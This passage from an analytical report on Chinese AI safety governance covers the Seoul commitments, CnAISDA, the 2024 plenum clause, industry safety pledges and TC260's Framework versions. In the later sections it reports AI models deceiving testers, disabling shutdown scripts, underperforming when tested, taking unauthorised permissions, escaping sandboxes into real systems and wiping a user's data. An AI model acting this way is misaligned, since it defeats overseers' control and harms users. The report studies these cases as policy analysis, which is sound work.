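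The people who drafted the commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so the others cannot all have been overlooked. Singer warns against assuming that they lacked interest but gives no reason for their absence. Singer suggests that China's later domestic pledges put less emphasis on red lines because these may have looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. That could also explain the companies' absence at Seoul.

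The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists Tencent as a participant, although Tencent did not sign the Seoul commitments. Zhipu signed them but is not on the list. In December 2024 Tencent, Alibaba and 15 other companies signed China's own AI Safety Commitments, parts of which use the same words as the Seoul text. Tencent therefore apparently had no objection to safety pledges as such. It may have preferred one offered by a Chinese state body, or one with less about thresholds.

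Two more Chinese start-ups, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025. Both had already signed the domestic pledges, whereas Zhipu had joined the Seoul commitments first.

Signing was the easy part, as a company then had to write its framework. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which was not one of the three Chinese signatories, published a framework with Concordia AI. It sets red lines and earlier warning signs for dangers such as biological weapons, self-replication and AI systems colluding with each other, and the laboratory evaluated 18 models against them. Concordia AI called this China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. If that is correct, neither Zhipu nor the two later signatories had published anything comparable in the 14 months after Seoul. (Concordia AI was describing its own work, and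 the description doesn't cover what the three companies have published since.)

### Paris and the founding of CnAISDA

China sent a much more senior official to the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 than it had sent to Bletchley. Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member, attended as Xi's special representative. But the summit had shifted its focus away from catastrophic risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes the final statement as mainly championing development. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

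The catastrophic-risk language came from a side event, where Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had founded. It has eight founding members:

- Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
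- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which are state-backed laboratories;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry.

None of them is a commercial AI developer. The scholars Xue Lan and Andrew Yao spoke at the launch, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, spoke about the association at another event in Paris. A document that CnAISDA shared at the launch called for early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Paris was an ideal occasion for companies to say something similar, since senior Chinese figures had already done so. 01.AI and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments there, but they left discussion of extinction to the scholars and Fu Ying.

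*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association to a small group of well-connected experts who wanted a Chinese institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs at Bletchley. Several Chinese panellists supported the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, a month before the plenum. Rival groups then seem to have competed for the role, and websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute appeared before any official one existed.

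Fu said that CnAISDA had government support but did not specify which part of the government. Singer and colleagues thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. In July 2025, five months after the launch, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at that commission, said publicly that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI recorded this as the first public confirmation by an official.

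CnAISDA was set up to deal with foreigners. In mid-2025 it had no apparent staff or budget of its own, its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. So although CnAISDA was a clear official signal, a company could reasonably take it as a signal about diplomacy.

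### Did Beijing approve first?

Before Zhang Peng signed the red lines, Xi had called for human control over AI and China had signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm. Concordia AI reported that Premier Li Qiang had also told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 that human control was a red line. Zhang signed in Beijing, at an event that a state-backed academy helped to host, and Fu Ying's name was also on the statement. He does not seem to have been getting ahead of the authorities.

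Some of the approval may have originated with the scientists. Participants at the Oxford meeting used the term "red lines" for AI more than two months before Li did. The term is common in Chinese politics, so Li may not have taken it from them, but the shared phrase doesn't show that the Beijing signatories took it from Li.

Executives could also conclude from scientists' experience that the state would tolerate warnings about AI at international venues. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that there would be a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind", in a briefing quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He later served on a UN advisory body on AI, and in 2025 he was still on a national committee that helps shape Chinese AI policy.

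In one earlier case, in May 2023, Chinese academics and "industry leaders" signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, published by the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety. If any of those leaders were running companies at the time, they signed five months before Xi's initiative, but if they were all former executives like Zhang Ya-Qin, we can learn little about companies from this case.

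Official approval does not easily explain why Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, since Xi's initiative and China's presence at Bletchley gave every company the same political cover. Zhipu's links to Tsinghua are a plausible reason. Its chief scientist teaches there, as do Yao and Xue, who had been signing similar statements with foreign colleagues. An executive in that circle would have heard the arguments about loss of control from people he respected, and would have been easy to invite. Official approval fits the other companies' behaviour better. Tencent and Alibaba signed only the domestic pledges, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed those before they signed anything international.

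The two explanations are hard to separate partly because Chinese leaders also tend to raise AI risk in front of foreigners, often at international meetings. Xi announced his initiative at an international forum. Li drew his red line at Davos, and Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gave a warning there in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. Ding called unchecked AI competition a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and said that a driver can't accelerate with confidence if the brakes aren't under control.

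For Zhipu, Beijing's diplomacy in late 2023 most likely made the subject safe to discuss, and the meetings provided an occasion to speak and the wording to use. On this account, official signals played a role, but the July 2024 decision came too late to be one of them. The vocabulary did not come from China's leadership. DigiChina's *Forum* dates Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI to July 2026, more than two years after Zhang signed a call to ban machines that seek power and deceive their makers.

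## The 2024 Third Plenum and the companies' December safety commitments

In July 2024 the Party leadership included AI safety in its reform programme for the next five years. On 24 December, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of voluntary safety pledges. The pledges closely resemble the commitments that Zhipu and 15 foreign companies had made in Seoul in May, two months before the Party's programme, so they may not have been a response to it.

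### The clause and its neighbours

A plenum is a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, which holds several in each five-year term. The third usually deals with economic reform, according to the China Studies Centre's *Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee*, and Caixin's *Plenum Explained* (2024) describes it as a twice-a-decade meeting that sets the framework for reform. The third plenum of 1978 launched "Reform and Opening Up", the turn towards markets and foreign trade, so officials and companies read these decisions carefully. The 2024 meeting ended on 18 July, and the Party published the full decision three days later. Executives who spoke at that year's World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai could not have been reacting to the text, because the conference took place in early July.

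The decision mentions AI four times, by ChinaTalk's count. One mention lists AI among strategic industries, and another names it as a field for cooperation with Belt and Road countries. The third concerns generative AI and seems to be about content control, since the official English text puts it under internet governance, in a chapter on reforming the cultural sector, next to plans for managing online public opinion and protecting minors.

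The safety clause comes 11 items later, in the chapter on national security. In the official English, the Party will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The literal version, "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds more like a regulator's job than a general intention. Translators also disagree, as they often do, over whether to translate *anquan* as "safety" or "security". BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) uses "AI security supervision system". The Party's own translators chose "safety", although Concordia AI noted that they had used "security" in some earlier documents.

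The rest of that item is about disasters, workplace accidents, food, drugs and biological hazards, and its last sentence covers both AI and cybersecurity. Sheehan was therefore confident that the clause does not refer to what chatbots write. He told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that this was the first time a document at this level had treated AI safety as a matter of public safety, and that some of the official explanations borrowed terms the Party had used for large industrial accidents.

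The clause's position is better evidence of what the drafters left out than of what they had in mind. Drafters worried mainly about hackers would also have put AI in the same sentence as cybersecurity, and contaminated food and factory fires are very different from an AI system that people cannot switch off. The clause doesn't name a harm, so it fits none of the three categories of risk language.

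Specialists still thought it important. Ng called it one of the strongest public signals that China's top leaders were concerned about AI safety, and Sheehan took it to mean that they intended to act.

### What officials said it meant

The Party's study guide on the decision, which CSIS translated in part, devotes one of its 100 questions to why China needs to regulate AI safety. It gives three reasons. First, AI is developing quickly and could change employment, unsettle law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. Second, China has to avoid repeating the mistake of "development first, governance later" and should give up growth that comes at the expense of safety. Third, China wants to help lead global governance, and other countries are already acting. The guide mentions American safety standards, European regulation and Britain's AI summit.

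The guide discusses risk in general terms. An executive who used it to work out what was safe to say would have concluded that jobs and privacy were safe topics. The guide also warns of "unpredictable" risks from a disruptive technology, but a reader would have to stretch that phrase to include loss of control.

The head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, gave his interpretation to the state news agency Xinhua on 12 August. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* summarised it as saying that China would develop its own large models and computing power, guide the use of AI across the economy, and write standards to maintain safety "bottom lines". AI companies would have found little in this to worry them or to encourage them to discuss catastrophic risks.

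An opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, went further. According to Sheehan, it stressed the potential dangers of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". "Controllable" had often meant controlled by the Chinese state, but here it describes a property of the models, a meaning much closer to the concern about loss of control. In November the same newspaper gave a full page to three expert essays on AI oversight. Concordia AI reports that one of them, on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), warned that interacting agents could cause sudden market crashes and that agents could manipulate people's emotions.

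In December a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, published an essay on AI and national security. According to Concordia AI, the scholar called AI safety a "key area of work for the next five years" because the plenum had included it. The scholar recommended preventing the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and also counted developing AI more slowly than other countries as a danger. The essay did not explicitly discuss loss of control.

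Within five months, official and semi-official writers had connected the clause to unemployment, technical standards, uncontrollable models and weapons of mass destruction. Sheehan called the early commentary mixed, and it became no clearer afterwards. Executives could find support in it for almost any remark about safety, but they could not tell from it which remarks the leadership would welcome. They also knew an older Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," which Chinese policy advisers often quote.

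### Putting the clause into practice

At the start of 2025, Concordia AI expected the government to implement the clause in some form but could not tell whether that would involve a national AI law or new institutions. Two months later, the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI.

The clearest follow-up was in emergency planning. On 25 February 2025 the government released a new National Emergency Response Plan, replacing one from 2005, which listed AI safety among the risks officials should monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China, which again grouped AI with disasters, workplace accidents, and food and drugs. This supports Sheehan's reading of the clause, since the leadership continued to place AI among the same kinds of hazards. But both events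 came after the companies had signed their pledges, so neither can explain why they signed.

Many observers had expected the clause to produce a Chinese AI safety institute that would test frontier models domestically. China instead set up CnAISDA, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". The municipal governments of Beijing and Shanghai established AI safety laboratories in the second half of 2024, but by January 2025 Concordia AI had seen no further news of the one in Shanghai.

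### Seventeen companies, six pledges

The companies' pledges came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and works closely with the ministry's think tank, CAICT. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA groups led by CAICT officials drew up recommendations and a "self-discipline" pledge, and Singer writes that these became the foundation for China's binding regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembered this had reason to treat the AI Safety Commitments as an early draft of its future obligations, and perhaps to sign so it could help shape them.

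The signatories include most of China's leading AI developers. Among them are the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the technology groups Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and iFlytek, an older AI company. They promised to:

1. give dedicated safety teams the resources they need;
2. test their models rigorously, including by red-teaming;
3. strengthen data security;
4. protect the software and hardware that AI runs on;
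5. be more transparent and allow outside oversight;
6. advance research on frontier AI safety, particularly for agents and for embodied AI, such as robots.

Large internet companies already have commercial reasons to do the third and fourth. The sixth is the most ambitious, but "frontier safety" names a field of research without identifying a specific risk. A company could sign all six without publicly saying that AI might kill people or escape human control.

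Concordia AI nevertheless judged the pledges the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken, and was encouraged by CAICT's follow-up. The think tank asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledges, including how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the two American companies explain what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The six pledges do not require Chinese companies to write such a document.

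The Seoul commitments do require such a document, and it must include red lines. The main difference between the two texts is that the Chinese pledges contain no red lines. The pledges go further than the Seoul commitments on data and infrastructure security, and include a promise of "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". That promise matters in China because DeepSeek and others publish their models for anyone to download.

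Without red lines, it is also harder to tell when a company has broken its commitments. Anyone can check whether a Seoul signatory has published a framework with thresholds, and AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments. But outsiders mostly have to rely on a company's own account of whether its safety team has enough resources.

### The July 2025 revision

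CAICT and the AIIA released a new version of the commitments at a CnAISDA session during WAIC in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, the first five pledges stayed the same. The sixth became slightly stronger but vaguer. It had committed companies to research, and now committed them to "preventing safety and security risks in frontier fields" and better assessing how people might abuse AI in "high-risk scenarios". It no longer mentioned agents or embodied AI, and it did not define the frontier risks. A new seventh pledge committed companies to join international discussions of AI safety and share their experience of identifying and reducing risks.

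Five more companies signed: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None is known mainly for building frontier models, so the pledges gained support but covered little more frontier AI development.

Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek joined the second round. Concordia AI wrote that the five had joined the original 17, which would make 22 companies, including DeepSeek. AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. Both could be right if the website kept the earlier signatories on its list and DeepSeek did not endorse the new text, but neither account settles this. DeepSeek's December signature is therefore poor evidence of its attitude the following July, when it was already world-famous.

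The same website summarises 43 common practices for carrying out the first six pledges, based on the information CAICT had started collecting in March. Concordia AI found the practices relatively generic. They don't describe any one company's safety work in detail, so a reader can't use them to compare, say, Alibaba's testing with Zhipu's. CAICT may have received much more than it published, and companies are generally more willing to disclose their weaknesses to a ministry's think tank than to their competitors.

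### Plenum or Seoul?

The best argument that the plenum led to the pledges is that one Chinese company signed in Seoul in May, while 17 signed at home in December, after the Party had made AI safety a national priority. A think tank under a ministry would naturally look for ways to act on a Party decision, and its request for progress reports was a mild form of supervision. Companies that expected regulation to follow also had good reason to look cooperative.

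However, the switch to a Chinese host and the removal of the red lines could each have attracted companies that stayed away from Seoul, whatever the plenum decided.

The AIIA was also working on AI safety before the plenum. In April 2024 it and CAICT launched a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions for models. Most of the questions dealt with content, data security and ethics, but some tested whether models were hostile to humanity or would help with hazardous chemicals. In September, after the plenum, CAICT and Alibaba Cloud, a leading developer, published the *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* (2024), compiled with some 30 other organisations. Among other risks, it warned that large models were making it possible for ordinary people to carry out cyberattacks. The December pledges are consistent with this earlier work, and it is not obvious that the work needed a Party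 decision to continue.

The evidence favours Seoul as the source of the pledges' wording. Singer saw good reasons, given the overlap in language, to think Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese text, and his account of the pledges' origins doesn't mention the plenum. Concordia AI, which followed the plenum clause closely, traced the emergency plan and the February Politburo session to that clause but compared the pledges with Seoul. CAICT's own *AI Risk Governance Report* (2024), published the same month as the pledges, starts from Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and says it draws widely on international experience.

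Most likely, the companies took the content of their promises from the Seoul summit, by way of CAICT, and so many signed because a state-backed body asked them to. The plenum may have made that body more eager to ask. A CAICT or AIIA document that named the plenum's clause as the reason for the pledges would make the case for the plenum's influence much stronger, but neither Singer nor Concordia AI cites one. The Seoul and plenum explanations also overlap, because the Party's own study guide justified the clause by pointing to foreign safety efforts, including the British summit that led to the Seoul one.

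### Who spoke for themselves?

The pledges show that 17 companies were willing to be associated with AI safety, but they are much weaker evidence of whether their leaders felt free to talk about danger. Each company signed as an institution, alongside 16 others, and a state-backed body had prepared the text. For a large developer, refusing might have attracted more attention than agreeing. An executive who warns of catastrophe in a speech, by contrast, chooses his own words and can't share the blame if officials dislike them.

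Concordia AI's review of 2024 includes no example of an executive mentioning the plenum when talking about risk, as some should have if it had made them bolder. Its examples of company leaders acknowledging frontier risks all come from a conference in June, a month before the plenum. There, the chief executive of the start-up Baichuan compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction.

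The later remarks on record are milder. In August, Zhou Hongyi, who runs the security company Qihoo 360, commented on a technical limit, acknowledging that it was impossible to eliminate hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact) from AI as it was then built, according to the China Media Project. At the World Internet Conference in November, an executive from the payments company Ant Group proposed a traffic-light system with "red lights" for AI applications that violate human values. This is general risk language at most, and Concordia AI's summary does not connect it to the plenum.

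Concordia AI's review is selective and could easily have missed a chief executive praising the clause at a provincial forum. It also appeared only weeks after the companies signed the pledges, so there had been little time for anyone to mention them in a speech. But executives could cite a safety commitment when they saw a use for it. At the June conference, Zhipu's chief executive drew attention to his company's signing of the Seoul commitments less than a month earlier.

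## The AI Safety Governance Framework and what companies took from it

In December 2024, 17 companies promised to study frontier safety but did not say which dangers worried them. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), published that September, had already listed AI-assisted weapons and machines that might try to take control from people, along with more familiar problems such as biased training data. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026. All three versions contain official wording on catastrophic risk that executives could have used.

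### Who writes it and why companies read it

TC260 publishes the Framework under the guidance of the CAC, and other institutions help write it. For version 2.0, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT-CC, brought together specialist institutions, research institutes and companies, according to the official statement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. TC260 organised the work on version 3.0 itself. The release notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two state institutes among the participants and mentions companies only as a group.

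Companies are not required to follow any version of the Framework. In a state television interview, CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained why they might follow version 3.0 anyway. Wen compared the document to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. The English version of the interview, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says that it "serves as a benchmark". Wen also expected companies that adopt the recommendations to win more trust from users. That would give executives a commercial reason to praise the Framework, whatever they think about AI risk.

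TC260 also turns parts of the Framework into standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that in January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 issued a draft map of the standards needed to implement it, and that some of those on labelling AI content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five grades in that version, from low to extremely serious. The grades depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Developers whose products might fall into the top grades have an interest in how the standard defines them.

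The Framework's provisions on catastrophic risk have been slower to turn into standards. On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 released guidelines for AI emergencies, which set four levels of severity and call for companies to form response teams and report significant incidents to regulators. Concordia AI found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in them and nothing on loss of control. The national standard for generative AI services also lacks TC260-003's sentence on deception and weapons. In the introduction to its translation of TC260's standard, CSET doubted that regulators could enforce even the stricter measures that remained, because Chinese developers compete so fiercely. A company that read the Framework only to prepare for inspections would therefore have had little reason to focus on loss of control.

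The Framework is partly aimed at foreigners. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 came with official English translations, and both refer to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless judged that the main audience was domestic, partly because TC260 launched version 2.0 at China's Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. Chinese executives therefore had more reason to see the Framework as a message to companies than to see CnAISDA that way.

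### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

The table compares the two versions on three risks. The wording of version 2.0 is as Sheehan and Singer quote it.

| Risk | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | AI could end up "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | There could be a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons, and terrorists "may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" |
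| Loss of control over AI | In the future, AI might copy itself, seek power and start "attempting to seize control from humans" | People should "retain the final decision-making authority", with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations" |
| Open-source models | Flaws in a foundation model "will lead to risk transmission to downstream models" | Open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'" |

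On weapons, the biggest change is in where the danger comes from. Version 1.0 describes a person who uses AI to do something that once took an expert. Version 2.0 adds that the knowledge may already be inside the model, because, as China Daily summarised it, developers train on broad datasets that may include the basics. This makes it the developer's problem as well as the user's. (The phrase "loss of control" in this passage refers to control over weapons knowledge. Anyone who counts how often the phrase appears in official documents will pick up this risk by mistake.)

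Both versions tell developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. But the table at the end of version 1.0, which matches risks to countermeasures, lists this advice under improper training data and data leaks. For weapons misuse, it lists removing features that people might abuse and tracing who uses a system for what. So the 2024 advice may have been as much about protecting secrets as about stopping terrorists. Sheehan and Singer present the 2025 advice as a direct answer to weapons misuse.

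Version 1.0 lists loss of control last among its risks, under ethics. Its countermeasure is emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other areas that affect public safety. These would help if an AI system running a power grid went wrong, but much less if a model misbehaved in the laboratory training it. Version 2.0 has an appendix on trustworthy AI that starts with human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese commentary that the new version had brought existential risks into policy. Sheehan and Singer treat such commentaries as a useful guide to how influential scholars read the text.

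The most novel part of Version 2.0 was its passage on open-source models. Version 1.0 encouraged developers to share technology on open-source terms, and its main concern was that products would inherit flaws from the models they were built on. According to Sheehan and Singer, Version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. They found its remedy unsatisfying because it only calls for stronger assessment of how flaws spread. One possible reason for the limited remedy is that companies that publish open models helped with the drafting. Another is that nobody had a good solution, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

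Sheehan and Singer attribute these changes mostly to what developers had done in the meantime. Chinese companies had released many open models, and reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had arrived. An executive who sounded more worried after September 2025 might therefore have been reacting to the same stronger models as TC260.

### Agents and self-improving AI in version 3.0

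In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It says AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which in turn speed up the next round. TC260 calls for "attention and vigilance" (a literal translation) over whether its speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control. It makes no forecast, but it describes the acceleration as already under way, whereas version 1.0 had put uncontrollable AI in the future.

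The principles are stronger too. In 2024, TC260 promised timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 text adds threats to human survival and development to this list, and calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. It also identifies out-of-control agent behaviour as a prominent risk.

Most of the material on agents is more practical than this. TC260 divides the risks into four groups:

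- an agent may have too many permissions, or someone may steal its credentials;
- it may misunderstand what the user wants, or an attacker may redirect it to another goal;
- the tools and plug-ins that it calls may be compromised;
- its memory may be wrong, polluted or stolen.

An appendix of nine pages then sets out a framework for managing agents, and takes up nearly a fifth of the Chinese text.

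TC260 lists the more alarming behaviour among the flaws of the models themselves. It warns that, to finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide what it can do or refuse instructions. A separate box gives examples from industry reports. Some models disabled their shutdown script. Others performed worse on purpose once they noticed that they were being tested. Some escaped from a test environment to improve their scores and broke into real systems outside. In the section on cyberattacks, TC260 adds that an agent with a legitimate task could decide by itself to complete it through an attack.

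TC260 doesn't name the companies whose models did these things. The last example closely resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated that case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If that incident was the source, an American company's accident entered official Chinese guidance within two months. Chinese executives could have read about it just as quickly and recognized its importance without TC260's guidance.

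The 2026 text criticises both closed and open models. Outsiders find it hard to check the safety mechanisms of closed models, and users cannot adjust them. With open models, people may remove or weaken the safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy. In a longer transcript of the CCTV interview, republished by 华侨网 (2026), the interviewer said that version 3.0 drew red lines for downloading and using open-source models.

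### Companies that helped to write it

Companies can engage with a document like this to different degrees, by helping to draft it, praising it in the media, citing it in their own reports, or changing how they build their models because of it.

Companies' role in drafting the framework is the easiest connection to demonstrate. The acknowledgements of version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily credited "leading enterprises" in general (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). Alibaba and Huawei also signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which came three months after version 1.0 called for industry conventions that go beyond what regulators require. But the acknowledgements do not show who argued for which parts of the text, and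 a company can supply engineers to a drafting committee even if its chief executive never mentions loss of control.

Participation also makes later statements harder to interpret. Suppose an Alibaba executive warned in 2026 that criminals could retrain open models. His warning would match the wording of version 2.0, and its timing would fit the claim that an official signal had made him bolder. But his own colleagues might have written that wording, so the match wouldn't show that the official signal had influenced him.

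Agents are an example of this circularity. In September 2025, a year before version 3.0, China Telecom released a white paper on AI agent security with Huawei, Ant Group, two universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025). It covered the risks that agents face and proposed ways to govern them. Huawei and Ant therefore had a published position on agents before TC260 wrote its appendix, which may have borrowed from theirs. But the ministry's institute was also a partner in the paper, so it is not an independent industry view. State bodies and companies were working on the problem together, and there may be no clear answer to who led.

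Echoes of the Framework would be better evidence of official influence if they came from a company that had no part in drafting it, or if they repeated distinctive wording that no company had used before the Framework. TC260's warning that open models help criminals is a poor example of such wording, because the idea was common in the field.

### Praise, echoes and citations

The people who explained the Framework to the public were mostly academics. Hong commented on version 2.0 and Wen discussed version 3.0 on television, but neither works for an AI developer. Even praise from a chief executive would be weak evidence of the company's views, because a company risks nothing by welcoming a document from the regulator that approves its products.

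Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek did write about similar risks elsewhere. They co-wrote a 2025 article in the journal Science on Chinese AI governance, which Concordia AI summarised after version 2.0 came out. The article acknowledged possible "extreme risks" from the misuse of open-source models, suggested more caution with frontier models, and urged Chinese developers to be more open about the evidence for their safety measures. This goes further than most company statements. But the lead drafters of two model AI laws also co-wrote the article, so the passage may have been theirs, and Concordia AI's summary does not connect it to the Framework. Version 1.0 had at least encouraged such work by saying that AI enterprises should join international exchanges and share their best practices.

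Company experts discussed agents at the China National Computer Congress in October 2026, after version 3.0 was out, as Li (2026) reported for China Youth Daily in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*. Wei Tao, a vice president of Ant Group and its chief technology security officer, considered agents clever but childish and very easy to mislead, and warned that attackers could get in through their databases and tools. He said that security people never worried about how wicked an agent might be. Xiao Yajun, deputy head of cybersecurity and privacy at Huawei, said that agents might form an unprecedented "super-complex system" and that the greatest difficulty was keeping them within set limits.

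Wei's remarks closely match the practical part of version 3.0, which covers hijacked tools and polluted memories. But he spoke about risk in general terms and played down the idea of a machine with bad intentions. Xiao came closer to describing loss of control, though he did not describe a catastrophe. Li's article doesn't mention the Framework, and both men's companies had worked on the earlier white paper. They also had recent examples to draw on. At the same congress, Xu Ke, a Tsinghua professor, described a student who told an agent to reproduce a software flaw in a sealed test environment. The agent instead tried the flaw on the student's work computer and wiped all the data.

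It is much less clear how often companies cite the Framework in annual reports, listing documents or model documentation. A citation there would be stronger evidence of the Framework's influence than praise at a conference, especially if the company said which recommendation it had followed and how it had tested the result. Even so, a company might do the work for other reasons and cite the Framework afterwards to present the work to regulators.

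### Did anyone build models differently?

Two months after version 2.0, CAICT published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). CAICT rated nine of them as medium risk and two as high risk, according to Concordia AI. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and the models resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. Developers may have finished some of these models before version 2.0 came out in September 2025, so the results cannot show that they ignored it. But version 1.0 had warned a year earlier that AI could write malicious code and find weaknesses to attack. Version 2.0 lists Alibaba in its acknowledgements, but that does not guarantee that the company's models were well protected.

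The best evidence of a possible change in practice comes from Moonshot, a Beijing start-up that publishes its models for download. On 23 October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking.

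This looks like the Framework's advice to exclude dangerous data, and came less than six weeks after version 3.0. However, the examples in versions 1.0 and 2.0 are all weapons. The advice says "such as", so a developer could extend it to hacking, but that would be the developer's own decision. Version 3.0 discusses AI-driven cyberattacks in much more detail, but Moonshot probably chose its training data before that version came out on 14 September. Training a large model takes time, so developers usually choose the data well before release.

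Moonshot's stated reason, to limit misuse, would make sense with or without official guidance. It is unclear whether the company's documentation cites the Framework. A citation would show that Moonshot knew the advice and wanted readers to know it, though the decision could still have come first. Without one, the rise in the model's hacking score from 33% to about 90% is enough to explain the decision. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) also discusses a sandbox breach involving Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, which would have given the company a more direct reason to worry.

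Moonshot's business model is another possible explanation. The company released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Users can train an open model to stop refusing harmful requests, which is the weakness that TC260 describes, but adding knowledge that was left out of its training takes more work. Removing the data is therefore one of the few protections that a developer of open models can apply before release. Chinese developers have promoted open models partly on the grounds that security teams can adapt them for defence, as The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), but a model with less knowledge of attacks is less useful to those teams. Moonshot accepted that drawback, which suggests that it took the risk of misuse seriously, but not that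 it learned to do so from TC260.

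## DeepSeek and Xi's February 2025 meeting with entrepreneurs

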